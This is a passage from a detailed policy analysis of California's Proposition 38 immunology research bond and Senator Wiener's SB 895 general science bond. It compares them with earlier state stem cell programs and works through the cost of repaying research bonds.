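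The institute must publish an annual report, including a summary of its administrative costs, and hire an outside accounting firm to audit it every year. The council must do the same for itself and for a random tenth of its grantees. The state Controller reviews the audits and holds a public meeting on them. A six-member oversight committee, led by the Controller, can recommend changes but cannot order them.

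The Department of Public Health has more power over the institute, but it reviews the funding agreement only every five years. The department can end the agreement if the institute's violations seriously frustrate the measure's purposes, but it must first give the institute a chance to correct the violations.

Outsiders will find the institute harder to investigate than CIRM because Proposition 38 exempts it from the laws on public records, open meetings and political ethics that apply to state agencies. In 2007 a public-records request revealed that a CIRM board member had lobbied for a grant to his own institute. Journalists may still be able to get letters that the new institute sends to the state, but they will have no right to its internal records.

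### The discount and the state's share of revenue

When a drug or technology developed with the bond money goes on sale, Californians cannot pay more for it in the first year than buyers anywhere else in the country. After that, their price must be at least 20 percent below the average elsewhere. CIRM never made such a firm promise on prices, but patients benefit only if a company chooses to sell the drug in California. Robert Kaplan, who wrote the official ballot argument against the measure, warned that companies might give priority to states without the discount.

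Supporters told voters that the bond was designed to pay for itself. Recipients must give the state 10 percent of their revenue from discoveries made with the bond money. The payments go to the General Fund until they cover the full cost of the bonds, including interest, and then to more immunology research.

News coverage often described this as 10 percent of the revenue from the drugs. But the state's 10 percent comes from what the university or institute earns, and companies normally make and sell the drugs. The measure generally requires these companies to pay at least 10 percent of their gross sales to the institution that licensed the discovery. At that minimum rate, the state receives:

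10% × 10% = 1% of sales

Repaying about $12 billion in principal and interest would therefore take $1.2 trillion in sales. Merck's Keytruda, a cancer immunotherapy and one of the world's best-selling drugs, brings in roughly $30 billion a year, so repayment would take the equivalent of 40 years of Keytruda sales. Universities may negotiate better terms, but the department can approve royalties as low as 5 percent, which would halve the state's share.

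The Legislative Analyst's Office said in the California Secretary of State's voter guide that the state might recover some or all of its costs, though this could take decades. Earlier programs suggest the state will recover very little. CIRM and CPRIT together had earned their states less than $5 million in royalties by the time of their renewal votes.

### What lawmakers can correct

Lawmakers can amend the measure by a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes, and they cannot change how the state pays out the bond money or what the money is for. This protects the most disputed parts, so the legislature cannot open the institute's half of the funding to competition or move money to another field, even if there are too few good immunology projects.

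Lawmakers probably can improve oversight. The measure's stated purposes include accountability and transparency, so they could argue that independent reviewers for every grant, or public access to the institute's records, would further those purposes.

Lawmakers might be able to add independent scientists to the council, because the rules on seats are separate from the rules on payments. But giving a university a seat would also let it compete for grants, and existing members could challenge that in court as a change to how the state pays out the money. Voters could change any part of the measure at another election.

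### Should voters choose the field?

Kaplan, a former associate director of the National Institutes of Health who now works at Stanford, supports public spending on medical research but objected to voters choosing the subject. He argued that "ballot-box science" favors well-known diseases over the best scientific opportunities and the greatest public health needs. Proposition 38 reserves at least $4.2 billion for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, but nothing for mental illness, kidney disease or eye disease.

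He preferred a state research agency that would cover many fields and shift money between them on expert advice. Senator Scott Wiener had proposed one, but the bill had not advanced. Voters will consider a general science bond in March 2028.

Supporters mainly argued that scientists could no longer rely on federal money. The Trump administration had canceled hundreds of research grants in California, though many were later restored. Supporters also said immunology was a broad choice, because the immune system plays a part in most diseases, and that immunotherapy already cures some cancers. The Alzheimer's Association and the Michael J. Fox Foundation, which funds Parkinson's research, were among the patient groups that endorsed the measure.

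Federal cuts are a good reason for a state to spend more on science but a weak argument for Proposition 38. The cuts affected many fields, and the measure replaces money in only one. It also reserves half for a single institute, whether or not that institute lost federal grants. GrowSF argued that the legislature could fund research from the yearly budget and award grants competitively. That would be a fairer way to replace lost grants, though lawmakers facing a deficit might not do it.

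Kaplan's argument about choosing fields also applies to the stem cell and cancer bonds. But CIRM and CPRIT let institutions compete for their grants, while Proposition 38 fixes in advance who will receive half the money, so even a voter who thought immunology was the best field to fund had reason to object.

### After the vote

The November 9 count showed 54.2 percent in favor. That figure may still change slightly, because the state has until December 11 to post certified results, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026). As of early December, nobody appears to have sued over the measure.

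Once the law takes effect, the department has 90 days to select the institute and sign an agreement. If the state files the official count on December 11, the deadline will fall in mid-March 2027.

The institute may not have to wait for a bond sale, because Proposition 38 provides a start-up loan of up to $100 million from the General Fund, which the state will recover from later bond proceeds. When lawsuits held up CIRM's bonds for almost three years, the agency had to ask philanthropists and the governor for loans. Michelson's measure provides no start-up loan for the council's grants.

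## A general science bond referred by the legislature for 2028

Robert Kaplan, who opposed Proposition 38, wanted California to have a research agency that could move money between fields. In August 2026 lawmakers agreed to ask voters for such an agency on March 7, 2028. Senate Bill 895, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would create the California Foundation for Science and Health Research and authorize $7.5 billion in general obligation bonds to fund it. The bond had shrunk to a third of its original size by the time Wiener secured the required two-thirds vote in each house.

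### From $23 billion to $7.5 billion

Wiener first proposed a similar foundation in 2025, in a bill without bonds. It stalled in a Senate committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 895 (Wiener)* (2026). That September he and Assemblymember José Luis Solache Jr. added a $23 billion bond to another bill, Senate Bill 607. In January 2026 they moved the bond into Senate Bill 895 and turned Senate Bill 607 into a bill on AI research at University of California institutes, as the Daily Bruin (2026) reported.

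Wiener wanted to protect California's scientists from the Trump administration, which had suspended or canceled more than 1,000 federal science grants in the state in 2025. Courts temporarily restored most of them. The University of California and the United Auto Workers, which represents its graduate student researchers, are often at odds, but they sponsored the bill together.

The state's finances were the first obstacle. California had a $35 billion structural deficit, a gap that would persist for years unless lawmakers acted, according to Jensen's *$23 Billion California Research Proposal Sidetracked*. In April the Senate Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for expensive bills that members mostly decide on behind closed doors. The committee released the bill in May after cutting the bond to $12 billion, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9.

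To reach the November 2026 ballot, the bill also had to pass the Assembly by June 25. On June 24 Wiener asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to send it to the floor in time, but the committee put it on its own suspense file. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?*, political insiders suspected that Assembly members were protecting an $11.25 billion housing bond, which voters might reject if another large bond was on the ballot. Wiener later said he understood why some people had that worry. James Milliken, the University of California's president, also blamed the budget and the state's limited ability to borrow.

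The committee revived the bill on August 13 by 12 votes to 1, but cut the bond again, to $5 billion. University faculty groups campaigned to restore the $12 billion. Two weeks later Wiener, legislative leaders and Governor Gavin Newsom settled on $7.5 billion and a vote in 2028. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on August 31, and the Senate agreed 28 to 9 the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB895* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 30.

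### What the legislature's approval cost

Wiener's bond shrank by $15.5 billion and was delayed by 16 months as it went through the legislature. Gary Michelson put his $8.4 billion immunology bond on the November 2026 ballot without a legislative vote. Delaying Wiener's bill still left the housing bond facing competition, because lawmakers could not keep Michelson's initiative off the ballot.

Other proposed bonds have also stalled in the legislature, where they must compete with lawmakers' other priorities. The Assembly passed a $12 billion education bond 69 to 1 in 2021, but the bill did not receive a final vote before the 2022 deadline, according to Ballotpedia's *California $12 Billion Education Bond Measure (2022)*. In 2024 lawmakers dropped a $10 billion housing bond to make room for school and climate bonds. Buffy Wicks, who authored the housing bond, chaired the Assembly committee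 that held up Wiener's bill in June 2026.

In return, Wiener gained the support of Newsom and the leaders of both houses. The August deal was the first time they had all backed the bond. He needed them, because the bill required two-thirds of the Senate, or 27 votes, and received 28. Dozens of patient groups, unions and universities had also registered their support by June, and nobody had registered opposition.

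It is less clear how much referral by the legislature will help with voters. In the March 2020 primary, they rejected a $15 billion school bond that lawmakers had referred to the ballot.

The bargaining changed more than the amount:

| | Draft of June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $12 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Council members | 11 to 13 | Up to 15 |
| Who appoints the largest group | Secretary of Government Operations (seven) | Governor (nine) |
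| Backgrounds required in that group | Five scientists, an economist and a patient advocate | A graduate-level researcher, a postdoctoral scholar and a research policy specialist |
| Who chooses the director | The secretary oversees the process | Governor |
| Prices of new drugs | Intended discount for Californians | Plans for affordable access, with no fixed discount |
| University buildings | No fixed sum | $1 billion |

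The transfer of power to the governor is smaller than it looks, because the secretary works for the governor. The looser qualifications matter more, because the governor could now fill six of the nine seats with people who have no scientific training.

Some changes improved the bill. The Assembly Committee on Health warned that all the council's terms could end at once and suggested letting the public comment on research priorities. The signed law staggers the first terms and requires an opportunity for public comment. No committee could correct Michelson's initiative in this way before the vote.

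### A foundation close to the governor

The foundation would belong to the Government Operations Agency, which is part of the governor's administration. Its council would set priorities, choose grants and adopt regulations, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 895* (2026). Besides the governor's nine appointees, the council would include a health care provider chosen by the Senate Rules Committee and an environmental or climate advocate chosen by the Assembly speaker. The head of the California Council on Science and Technology, which advises the state, would have a seat. The University of California, California State University and the state's private colleges would also have representatives, though the two public systems may leave their seats unfilled.

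Council members would serve four-year terms without Senate confirmation. The law has the governor appoint the director, although the official digest printed above it still describes the secretary as overseeing the choice. Newsom will have left office by 2028, so a successor would choose the director and the first council members.

That governor would have a lot of control over the foundation's money. Six people would decide when to sell bonds: the Treasurer, the Controller, the Director of Finance, the foundation's director and two council members. The governor would choose the last four, enough to approve or block a sale.

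A governor could also stop the grants by not appointing council members, because the council cannot approve grants while more than six of its nine seats are vacant. This would be easiest at the start, before anyone had been appointed. Later it would take longer, because members can stay for up to a year after their terms end. CIRM is less exposed to any one politician because its founders divided the appointments among several elected officials and university chancellors.

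### From application to grant

The law requires the council to award money based on its priorities and on scientific merit, as judged through "an open, competitive, scientific peer review process". Under a separate section, the council "may" set up review panels, but it would struggle to meet the peer review requirement without them. This requirement is stronger than the rule in Proposition 38, which makes outside review optional.

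The panels would assess a proposal's scientific merit, its likely benefit to Californians' health or the state's environment, and the researchers' experience. Reviewers could not have ties to an applicant, the same rule as in Proposition 38. They could come from California, whereas CIRM used scientists from other states to score its early proposals. The council would make the final choice in public, but it would not have to follow the panels' rankings or explain any departure from them.

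Recusal would again be the main protection against conflicts of interest. At least three council seats are for representatives of likely grant recipients, a much smaller share than on CIRM's original board or Michelson's council, though the governor could appoint more. Members could normally vote on research into a disease that they or a close relative has, although the Institute of Medicine had advised CIRM to treat such ties as conflicts.

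Universities, medical centers, research institutes and private companies could apply for grants, loans or contracts, as could federal energy and space laboratories in California. A project could include scientists outside California if it spent at least 75 percent of its money from the foundation on research in the state. Unlike Proposition 38's competitive grants, the foundation's awards would not require applicants to have a seat on the council.

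The law reserves part of the $7.5 billion:

- **Buildings:** $1 billion, of which California State University would get $750 million and the University of California $250 million. The universities would submit projects to the Department of Finance, which could release the money through the state budget.
- **High-risk research:** at least 10 percent, or $750 million, for a program called Cal-ARPA. Its model is DARPA, the Pentagon agency known for funding ambitious technology projects.
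- **Commercialization:** at least $250 million to help turn research into products, with priority for applicants who can show job growth, possible manufacturing in California or other sources of money.

Up to 3 percent, or $225 million, may go to administration. If each reserved program received its minimum, about $5.3 billion would remain for everything else.

Within that sum, the foundation must give priority to research hurt by federal cuts and to work that could help California's economy. But the foundation could replace only a small part of federal funding. The University of California alone won about $5 billion in federal research awards in 2024. Spread over ten years, $7.5 billion would provide $750 million a year for the whole state.

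### Whether AI is on the list

The signed text names 14 fields:

1. Biomedical research, including cures for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's
2. Public health, including new health threats
3. Disease prevention
4. Healthy and safe behaviors, communities and environment
5. Wildfire prevention
6. Behavioral health, including addiction
7. Climate
8. Weather
9. The ocean, including sea level rise
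10. Coastal and marine ecosystems and resources
11. Agriculture and water
12. Emerging technologies
13. The safety, effectiveness and security of drugs, biological products, medical devices, food and cosmetics
14. Earthquakes and related geological hazards

The law does not list computing or AI by name. The closest entry is "emerging technologies", which the law does not define. University summaries such as UC Irvine's *SB 895* repeat the phrase.

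The same section also lets the foundation fund industries that the state's economic plan classes as "Bet" or "Accelerate". The plan, published by California Jobs First, uses "Bet" for emerging industries of high strategic importance and "Accelerate" for growing ones that are ready to expand. It lists AI, quantum technology, robotics and fusion under "Bet", and computer hardware and software under "Accelerate". AI and computing research therefore qualify, although this is not clear from the 14 fields alone.

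This provision appears to have been added late. The Assembly committee's detailed summary of the June draft includes "emerging technologies" but not the economic plan. The governor's business office can update the plan without a legislative vote, so it could remove AI from the list. AI research could still qualify, because the law introduces its fields with "including, but not limited to".

The law does not treat the safety of technology as a separate field, and it mentions safety mainly in connection with medicines, food and other consumer products. Researchers working to make AI systems reliable could still apply under AI research or emerging technology, but the law reserves no money for their work, and its preference for jobs and economic growth may favor commercial projects.

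### One field or many

A broad mandate lets the council shift money when a field runs short of good proposals or a new problem becomes urgent. CIRM's founders could not have known that the federal government would lift its limits on stem cell grants within five years. CIRM had to keep spending within its field, whereas a general foundation could have moved some of the money elsewhere.

The disadvantage is that no field can count on much money. Divided evenly among the 14 fields, the unreserved $5.3 billion would provide less than $380 million each, compared with $8.4 billion for immunology. Peer reviewers can rank two Alzheimer's proposals, but their scores do not measure whether California needs Alzheimer's research more than wildfire research. The council will also have to make that choice based on its own priorities, which a new governor could change by appointing new members.

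The general science bond could also make it harder to renew bonds for specific fields. Jensen noted that the general bond includes no money for CIRM but could make the agency appear redundant when it next asks voters for funds.

### Changing the law after the vote

The foundation's grant money would have a continuous appropriation, so it would not depend on the yearly budget, except for the university buildings. Lawmakers could amend the law with a two-thirds vote of each house and the governor's signature, as long as the change was "consistent with" the law's intent and furthered it. Proposition 38 has the same threshold.

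But only the section of Senate Bill 895 that creates the foundation and authorizes the bonds will go to voters. The rule on amendments is in another section, so a later legislature could argue that it may repeal the rule like any ordinary law.

Under Article XVI, the legislature can cancel unsold bonds. This power may not extend to citizens' initiatives, but it clearly covers a referred measure like this one. If the state had sold $2 billion of the bonds, a later legislature could cancel the other $5.5 billion without asking voters again.

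## State programs that depended on their legislatures

New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and New York also responded to President Bush's 2001 limits on embryonic stem cell grants by paying for stem cell research. They began between 2004 and 2007 and, unlike California, used money that their legislatures controlled. New York awarded about two-thirds of the sum it had promised and then closed its program. Connecticut provided nearly all the money it had promised over ten years, and Maryland is still making grants after 20 years. New Jersey tried to switch to borrowing, but its voters rejected the plan.

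| Program | Promised | Awarded | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $600 million over 11 years | $396 million over about 13 years | No new grants since 2021; law repealed at the end of 2025 |
| Connecticut | $100 million over ten years | More than $90 million by June 2015 | Yearly minimum gone from the law by 2018 |
| Maryland | A sum set each year | Nearly $250 million since 2006 | Operating on $15.5 million a year |
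| New Jersey | $450 million over ten years, by bond | None of the bond; about $23 million in earlier appropriations | Bond rejected in 2007; program over by 2015 |
| California (CIRM), for comparison | $3 billion | Nearly all of it | Operating on a second bond |

### New York

The New York State Stem Cell Science program, or NYSTEM, began in 2007. The state was to provide the first $100 million, and the insurer Health Insurance Plan of New York was to provide the other $500 million, at no more than $50 million a year. It was unclear when the insurer's money would become available, according to Gawrylewski's *NY stem cells get green light*.

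A board in the state health department awarded the grants. The law required peer review and normally limited any one institution to a quarter of the money appropriated, a safeguard that California's 2026 immunology bond lacks. But the board could make grants only "subject to annual appropriations", according to the New York State Senate's *Empire state stem cell board*.

The state followed its plan until the 2010–11 fiscal year, when it cut annual funding from $50 million to $44.8 million, according to the *Report on The Empire State Stem Cell Program* (2012). The report came from the Associated Medical Schools of New York (AMSNY), whose members received most of the grants. The cut of about 10 percent was mild for a state recovering from a deep recession.

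The grants fell much further behind, well before anyone voted to end NYSTEM. The program had awarded nearly $223 million by April 2012 and a little over $350 million by early 2018, when Niedzwiadek (2018), in *Stem cell researchers plead for funding program*, reported on its supporters' efforts to save it. Awards between those dates averaged little more than $20 million a year, less than half of the $44.8 million. In 2015 Governor Andrew Cuomo announced $36 million in awards and then delayed sending them out for months.

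In 2020 NYSTEM invited applications for another round of grants, to fund about 70 projects at a total cost of $50 million, but it never made the awards. Early the next year Cuomo proposed eliminating the program. Jonathan Teyan, AMSNY's chief operating officer, told lawmakers that some scientists had passed up other grants to apply (Teyan (2021), in *Testimony of Jonathan Teyan, Chief Operating Officer, AMSNY at Budget Hearing*).

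Lawmakers accepted Cuomo's proposal in April 2021, barring new grants but letting existing contracts run until 2025. A spokesman for the state budget office said universities and private researchers could continue the work while the health department concentrated on its "core mission of delivering direct services" (Kaufman 2021, *In blow to health care's innovation economy, state cancels funding*).

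A shortage of money does not fully explain the decision. The same budget gave the health department $5.8 billion more than Cuomo had requested, according to the New York State Assembly's *Recommended Changes to the Executive Budget*. Some of the increase was federal money for home care, but a full year of NYSTEM would have cost less than 1 percent of the total increase. Lawmakers also restored $2.43 million for spinal cord research that Cuomo had wanted to cut, but chose not to save the stem cell program.

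NYSTEM's success did not protect it either. The program had given nearly $24 million to Lorenz Studer, a Parkinson's researcher at Memorial Sloan Kettering. His work led to a company, BlueRock Therapeutics, which the drugmaker Bayer bought in 2019 in a deal that valued it at about $1 billion. Ten Nobel laureates in New York, none of them funded by NYSTEM, asked state leaders to keep the program, according to AMSNY (2022).

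Crain's New York Business reported in *Stem cell research hits inflection point* (2022) that, a year after the closure, scientists who had relied on NYSTEM had run out of its money, and some had stopped work on treatments nearly ready for clinical trials. An Assembly member introduced a bill in June 2021 to keep the board going (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A7984*, 2021), but the existing law expired on schedule at the end of 2025.

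The Wadsworth Center, the health department's laboratory, gives the final count as 372 awards worth $396 million. Kaufman's article has a higher estimate of $490 million, but the official figure is more reliable because it comes from the completed program. New York has since put smaller sums into recruiting, including $10 million in its 2025 budget to help medical schools hire and keep leading life scientists (D'Ambrosio, 2025, *State invests in biomedical workforce as feds pull back funding*).

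### Connecticut and Maryland

Connecticut's lawmakers promised less money and gave the program a source of income. A law that Governor Jodi Rell signed in June 2005 appropriated $20 million for stem cell grants. It also directed $10 million a year to the grants from fiscal 2008 to fiscal 2015, using the state's share of a settlement with tobacco companies, according to the State of Connecticut's *About Connecticut's Stem Cell Research (SCR) Program*. The total was $100 million.

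By June 2015, Connecticut's program had allocated more than $90 million to over 190 projects at Yale, the University of Connecticut and other institutions (Connecticut Innovations, 2015). Connecticut Innovations, a state-backed investment body, had taken over the program in October 2014, and the state had renamed it the Regenerative Medicine Research Fund.

Lawmakers then extended the funding commitment but later removed its guaranteed minimum. In 2016 the law still guaranteed at least $10 million a year through June 2019, according to Justia's *2016 Connecticut General Statutes* (2016). The version in Justia's *2018 Connecticut General Statutes* (2018) provides only that "funds shall be available", with no minimum. The change apparently came in a special session in 2017, judging by the list of amendments in CounselStack's *Connecticut Statutes*. The legislature needed only an ordinary law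 to remove a multi-year guarantee made by an earlier one. The fund remained in law in 2023, when lawmakers amended its rules.

Maryland never matched New York's headline figure, but its program has lasted longer. BioBuzz's *Maryland Stem Cell Research Commission Awards More Than $12.6M* reports that the state has put nearly $250 million into more than 750 projects since the Maryland Stem Cell Research Act of 2006. That averages about $12.5 million a year.

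The Maryland Technology Development Corporation, which helps new companies, runs the state's stem cell research fund with money from the yearly state budget. The governor's budget for fiscal 2027 reduced the corporation's general funds but kept stem cell research at $15.5 million, the same as the year before, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026). The fund was the corporation's largest program, and lawmakers and the governor could easily have cut it but did not.

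The program may have survived partly because it has changed with the field. The Maryland Stem Cell Research Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists grants that now cover clinical trials, commercialization and help with manufacturing as well as early discoveries. The program's small size probably helps too, since cutting it would save the state very little.

### The bond New Jersey rejected

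In 2004 New Jersey became the first state to approve state funding for embryonic stem cell research, and lawmakers appropriated about $23 million for grants in the first few years. In July 2007 Governor Jon Corzine proposed a much larger program, financed by borrowing $450 million over ten years. The legislature put the plan on the November ballot as the *New Jersey Stem Cell Research Bond Act*.

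In 2007, New Jersey voters rejected a $450 million bond for stem cell research by 53 percent to 47, the first time in 17 years that the state had turned down a statewide ballot question (McCook, *NJ nixes stem cell research*, 2007). An earlier poll had shown voters in favor by 57 percent to 36 (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question Two (2007)*). Corzine had campaigned heavily for the bond, promising cures and an influx of leading scientists (News 12, *NJ voters reject $450 million for stem cell work*, 2007).

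Most press accounts attributed the measure's defeat to its cost, though *Stem Cell Research in New Jersey* (Reynolds 2007) called the evidence inconclusive. But New Jersey voters approved $200 million of other state bonds the same day, and the stem cell measure was the only state bond in the country to fail, according to the USC Gould School of Law. Texans approved $3 billion for cancer research that day. New Jersey voters also rejected a plan to spend some sales tax revenue on property tax relief, which suggests some general distrust of the state's financial plans.

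Reynolds also pointed to how the measure reached the ballot. It came from the legislature and had less grassroots support than California's initiative. According to a newspaper headline cited by Ballotpedia, the organizers conceded that their effort had been late and lukewarm. But Texas's cancer bond also came from the legislature, so referral alone can't explain the defeat.

A ballot measure to secure ten years of funding in New Jersey failed. The state's smaller program had ended by 2015, as had Illinois's, according to Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states*.

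### What state grants paid for

Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology who also served on the Institute of Medicine committee that reviewed CIRM, has tried to measure what these programs achieved. In *Nature Biotechnology* in 2010, he and his colleagues described a database of every grant made by six state programs (those of the four states above, California and Illinois) between December 2005 and the end of 2009, nearly 750 grants worth about $1.3 billion in total.

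Since 2007 these states had together spent more each year on human embryonic stem cell research than the federal government, according to Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. The share of grant money that went to embryonic work varied widely, from 97 percent in Connecticut and 75 percent in California to 21 percent each in New York and New Jersey. The Burrill Report's version, published under the same title, swaps the Connecticut and California figures. Georgia Tech's version is more likely to be right because it comes from Levine's own institution.

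Even in California and Connecticut, fewer than a fifth of the grants went to research that was clearly ineligible for federal money. Most of the scientists could therefore, in principle, have applied to the National Institutes of Health. This weakens the usual account that the programs paid for research the federal government would not fund.

The programs drew people into stem cell research. Of the scientists with state grants, 41 percent in California and 71 percent in Maryland had never received federal money for such research. Levine cautioned that some might have relabeled their existing work as stem cell research to qualify. If so, the number of papers labeled as stem cell research would rise even though the scientists' work hadn't changed.

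### Did funded states publish more?

The second study, published in *Cell Stem Cell* in 2015, looked at papers instead of grants. Levine and four students calculated what share of American stem cell papers had at least one author from California, Connecticut, Maryland or New York. They counted papers on human embryonic stem cells and on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells. They did the same for fields without dedicated state programs, including cancer and RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. They called a state "over-performing" if its share of stem cell papers was much larger than its share of papers in the other fields.

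California's share of embryonic stem cell papers rose from about 25 percent in 2002–03 to 42 percent in 2012–13, when its share of cancer papers was 18 percent. Papers whose acknowledgments credited California state funding grew from about 3 percent of the national total in 2006–07 to more than 20 percent in 2012–13, according to California Stem Cell Report's *The California Stem Cell Agency and "Over-Performance"* (2015). In RNA interference, the figure was under 2 percent for the whole period.

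These numbers allow a rough upper limit on CIRM's effect. Suppose that none of the papers crediting state money would have existed without it. Removing them from both California's count and the national count gives:

(42 − 20) / (100 − 20) ≈ 27%

That is close to the state's share before the program began, so CIRM's grants could account for nearly all of the increase. The true effect must be smaller, because many papers have several funders and some scientists would have found other money.

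Connecticut had published very little on embryonic stem cells through 2005. After state funding began, about 67 percent of its papers in the field credited the program, and its share of national papers in the field was larger than its other research would predict. New York's and Maryland's shares were similar to their shares in other fields, and only about 3 percent of national papers credited each state's funding in 2010–13. Levine thought this might still count as a success, because both states had kept up while others invested heavily.

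### Why the studies can't settle the cause

California already led in 2002–03, with a 25 percent share, before the state had spent anything, partly because Geron, which paid for much of the early research, was based there. States with strong scientists also had more reason to set up programs, so the funding was partly a result of that strength.

Another drawback of using shares, which the 2015 paper acknowledges, is that one state can gain only if others lose, as with the scientists CPRIT recruited from other states. The cancer comparison is also slightly flawed, because CPRIT was by then funding cancer research in Texas on a large scale.

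*Nature Biotechnology*'s grant data and the 2015 counts provide little evidence of what would have happened without state money. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* offers a stronger test by comparing trends before and after state funding began. It divides the states into those that funded the field in 2005–06, those that began in 2007–08, and the rest. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose steeply in the early group and fell in the states without funding. The similar starting trends make it harder to argue that the early states were pulling ahead anyway. But California belongs to the early group and may account for much of the rise.

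*State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009-2016* (2018) reports over-performance in California, Connecticut, Maryland, Massachusetts and Wisconsin. Wisconsin had none of the six programs in Levine's database, but James Thomson had first isolated human embryonic stem cells there in 1998. New York, which ran the largest state program outside California, is not on the list. The paper concludes that a favorable state policy may be one of several causes of over-performance.

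None of this research directly tests the effect of insulating funding from the legislature. Connecticut did well with money from its legislature, so a bond was evidently not necessary. SSTI, an organization that follows state science policy, instead concluded from the 2015 paper that states may gain most by moving early and funding a field consistently. Connecticut did both, while New York started later and its funding was uneven.

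### California's size

California's larger population explains only part of the difference between its funding and that of the other states. By the end of 2018 CIRM had committed $2.67 billion, almost seven times what NYSTEM awarded in total, but California has only about twice as many people as New York.

The following figures divide the average yearly spending by each state's population in 2010:

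| State | Source of the money | Dollars per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2006–2018 | Bonds | $5.50 |
| Connecticut, 2006–2015 | Legislature | $2.70 |
| Maryland, 2006–2026 | Legislature | $2.20 |
| New York, 2008–2021 | Legislature | $1.60 |

New York promised only about $2.80 per resident, so it would have spent less per resident than California even without delayed payments or budget cuts. New Jersey's bond would have provided about $5 per resident, close to California's figure, and CPRIT's $300 million a year comes to about $12 per Texan.

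The bond programs were larger per resident as well as in total. Borrowing makes it easier to promise a large sum, and states with more enthusiasm for research may also have been more willing to borrow for it. Either way, the size of California's commitment explains its lead better than its population does.

This advantage is different from being insulated from the legislature. Texas lawmakers must release CPRIT's bond money every two years, yet the program is the most generous of all. Similarly, Connecticut made a modest funding commitment with its own source of revenue, and it survived for ten years without constitutional protection.

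### The case for being able to stop

Once the federal limits on stem cell grants ended in 2009, a state legislature could close its program or move the money to something more useful, but California's lawmakers could not do either with CIRM.

On this view, New York's decision was defensible because federal grants were available and companies such as Bayer were investing in the field. Todd Evans, a stem cell researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine, disagreed. He told Crain's that NYSTEM had paid for experimental work that the National Institutes of Health rarely supports. Both points can be true, and the state published no evaluation weighing them when it ended the program.

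The timing does not fit the argument well, however. New York closed NYSTEM 12 years after the federal change, but if federal policy was the reason, lawmakers could have acted in 2009 or 2010. Embryonic research had also made up only about a fifth of NYSTEM's early grants. Connecticut and Maryland made better use of their flexibility by widening their programs to cover regenerative medicine and commercial development.

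New York's program, NYSTEM, lost its funding mainly because the state's leaders lost interest in it. The program lost only a tenth of its yearly budget after the 2008 crisis, but it lost all of it in 2021, when the legislature was adding money elsewhere. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* warned that state research money is precarious because states are more exposed to economic swings than the federal government. NYSTEM's closure shows that a program can also lose its funding when the state's budget is healthy.

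New York also ended its program in a way that did avoidable damage. The state honored existing contracts, which gave current grantees time to finish or find other funders, but it had invited applications for a new round of grants that it never funded. A legislature can set aside the money for each round before scientists apply and still keep the power to end the program.

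## What borrowing for research costs

The Legislative Analyst's Office says California's $8.4 billion immunology bond will probably cost between $10 billion and $12 billion to repay, before adjusting for inflation. After that adjustment, the office says, borrowing adds only about 10 percent to the cost.

### How a state repays a bond

Part of each yearly payment covers interest on what the state still owes, and the rest reduces the debt. If the state pays the same amount every year, that amount is:

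A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the sum borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of years. Payments of this size exactly cover the loan and its interest.

Suppose California sold all $8.4 billion of the Proposition 38 bonds on one day, at 4 percent interest, and repaid them over 20 years:

A = $8.4 billion × 0.04 / (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ≈ $618 million

In the first year, $336 million of the payment is interest, and the other $282 million reduces the debt. The state then owes less, so interest falls to $325 million in the second year and to about $24 million in the last. The 20 payments total $12.4 billion, of which about $4 billion is interest.

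The official estimate in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 38* (2026) is slightly lower, at $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years. That totals $10 billion to $12 billion. The actual payments will also vary more from year to year than in the example, because the Treasurer will sell the bonds in portions and the yearly cost will build up gradually.

News reports usually gave the total as $12 billion, which is closer to an earlier estimate by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025). In December 2025 the office expected payments of about $500 million a year for 25 years, or $12.5 billion. Robert Kaplan still used the 25-year figure in his ballot arguments, so the official voter guide gave two different repayment periods. He also wrote that the measure would require about $8.4 billion in repayments, which understated his case because it left out the interest.

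The repayment period can affect a bond's total cost more than its size does. In April 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that Senator Wiener's general science bond, then $23 billion, would cost $41.1 billion over 30 years at 4.25 percent interest, or $44.9 billion at 5 percent. At 4.25 percent over 30 years, the $7.5 billion version that voters will consider in 2028 would cost about $13.4 billion. That is more than Proposition 38 would cost, although the science bond would raise $900 million less for research. Its yearly payments would be lower, at about $450 million.

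### The cost after inflation

A dollar that the state pays in 2046 will be worth less than a dollar it borrows now. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the last $618 million payment in the example will buy only what $342 million buys today. Converting all 20 payments into today's dollars gives:

$618 million × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) / 0.03 ≈ $9.2 billion

This is 9.5 percent more than the $8.4 billion borrowed, close to the official estimate of about 10 percent. The state pays 4 percent interest, but inflation is 3 percent, so its real interest rate is about 1 percent.

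The gap between the two measures grows with the length of the loan. In an example from the Legislative Analyst's Office, a 30-year bond at 4 percent costs about 15 percent more than paying up front, after adjusting for inflation. Without that adjustment, the formula gives total payments 73 percent higher than the amount borrowed.

The real cost also depends on a guess about future inflation. If inflation were 2 percent instead of 3, the $8.4 billion loan would cost 20 percent more than paying cash, because the state's payments would be the same but worth more in real terms.

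Lawmakers writing a budget need the yearly figure, $500 million to $600 million, because they cannot spend that money on anything else. The 10 percent figure is the right one for deciding whether to borrow or pay cash. The $12 billion total is the least useful because it adds up payments from different years as if a dollar were worth the same in each, so comparing it directly with $8.4 billion makes borrowing look more expensive than it is.

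The comparison with cash assumes that the state already has the money. Texas did when it set aside a surplus for dementia research, but California would have had to find $8.4 billion while facing a persistent deficit.

### What CIRM and CPRIT cost

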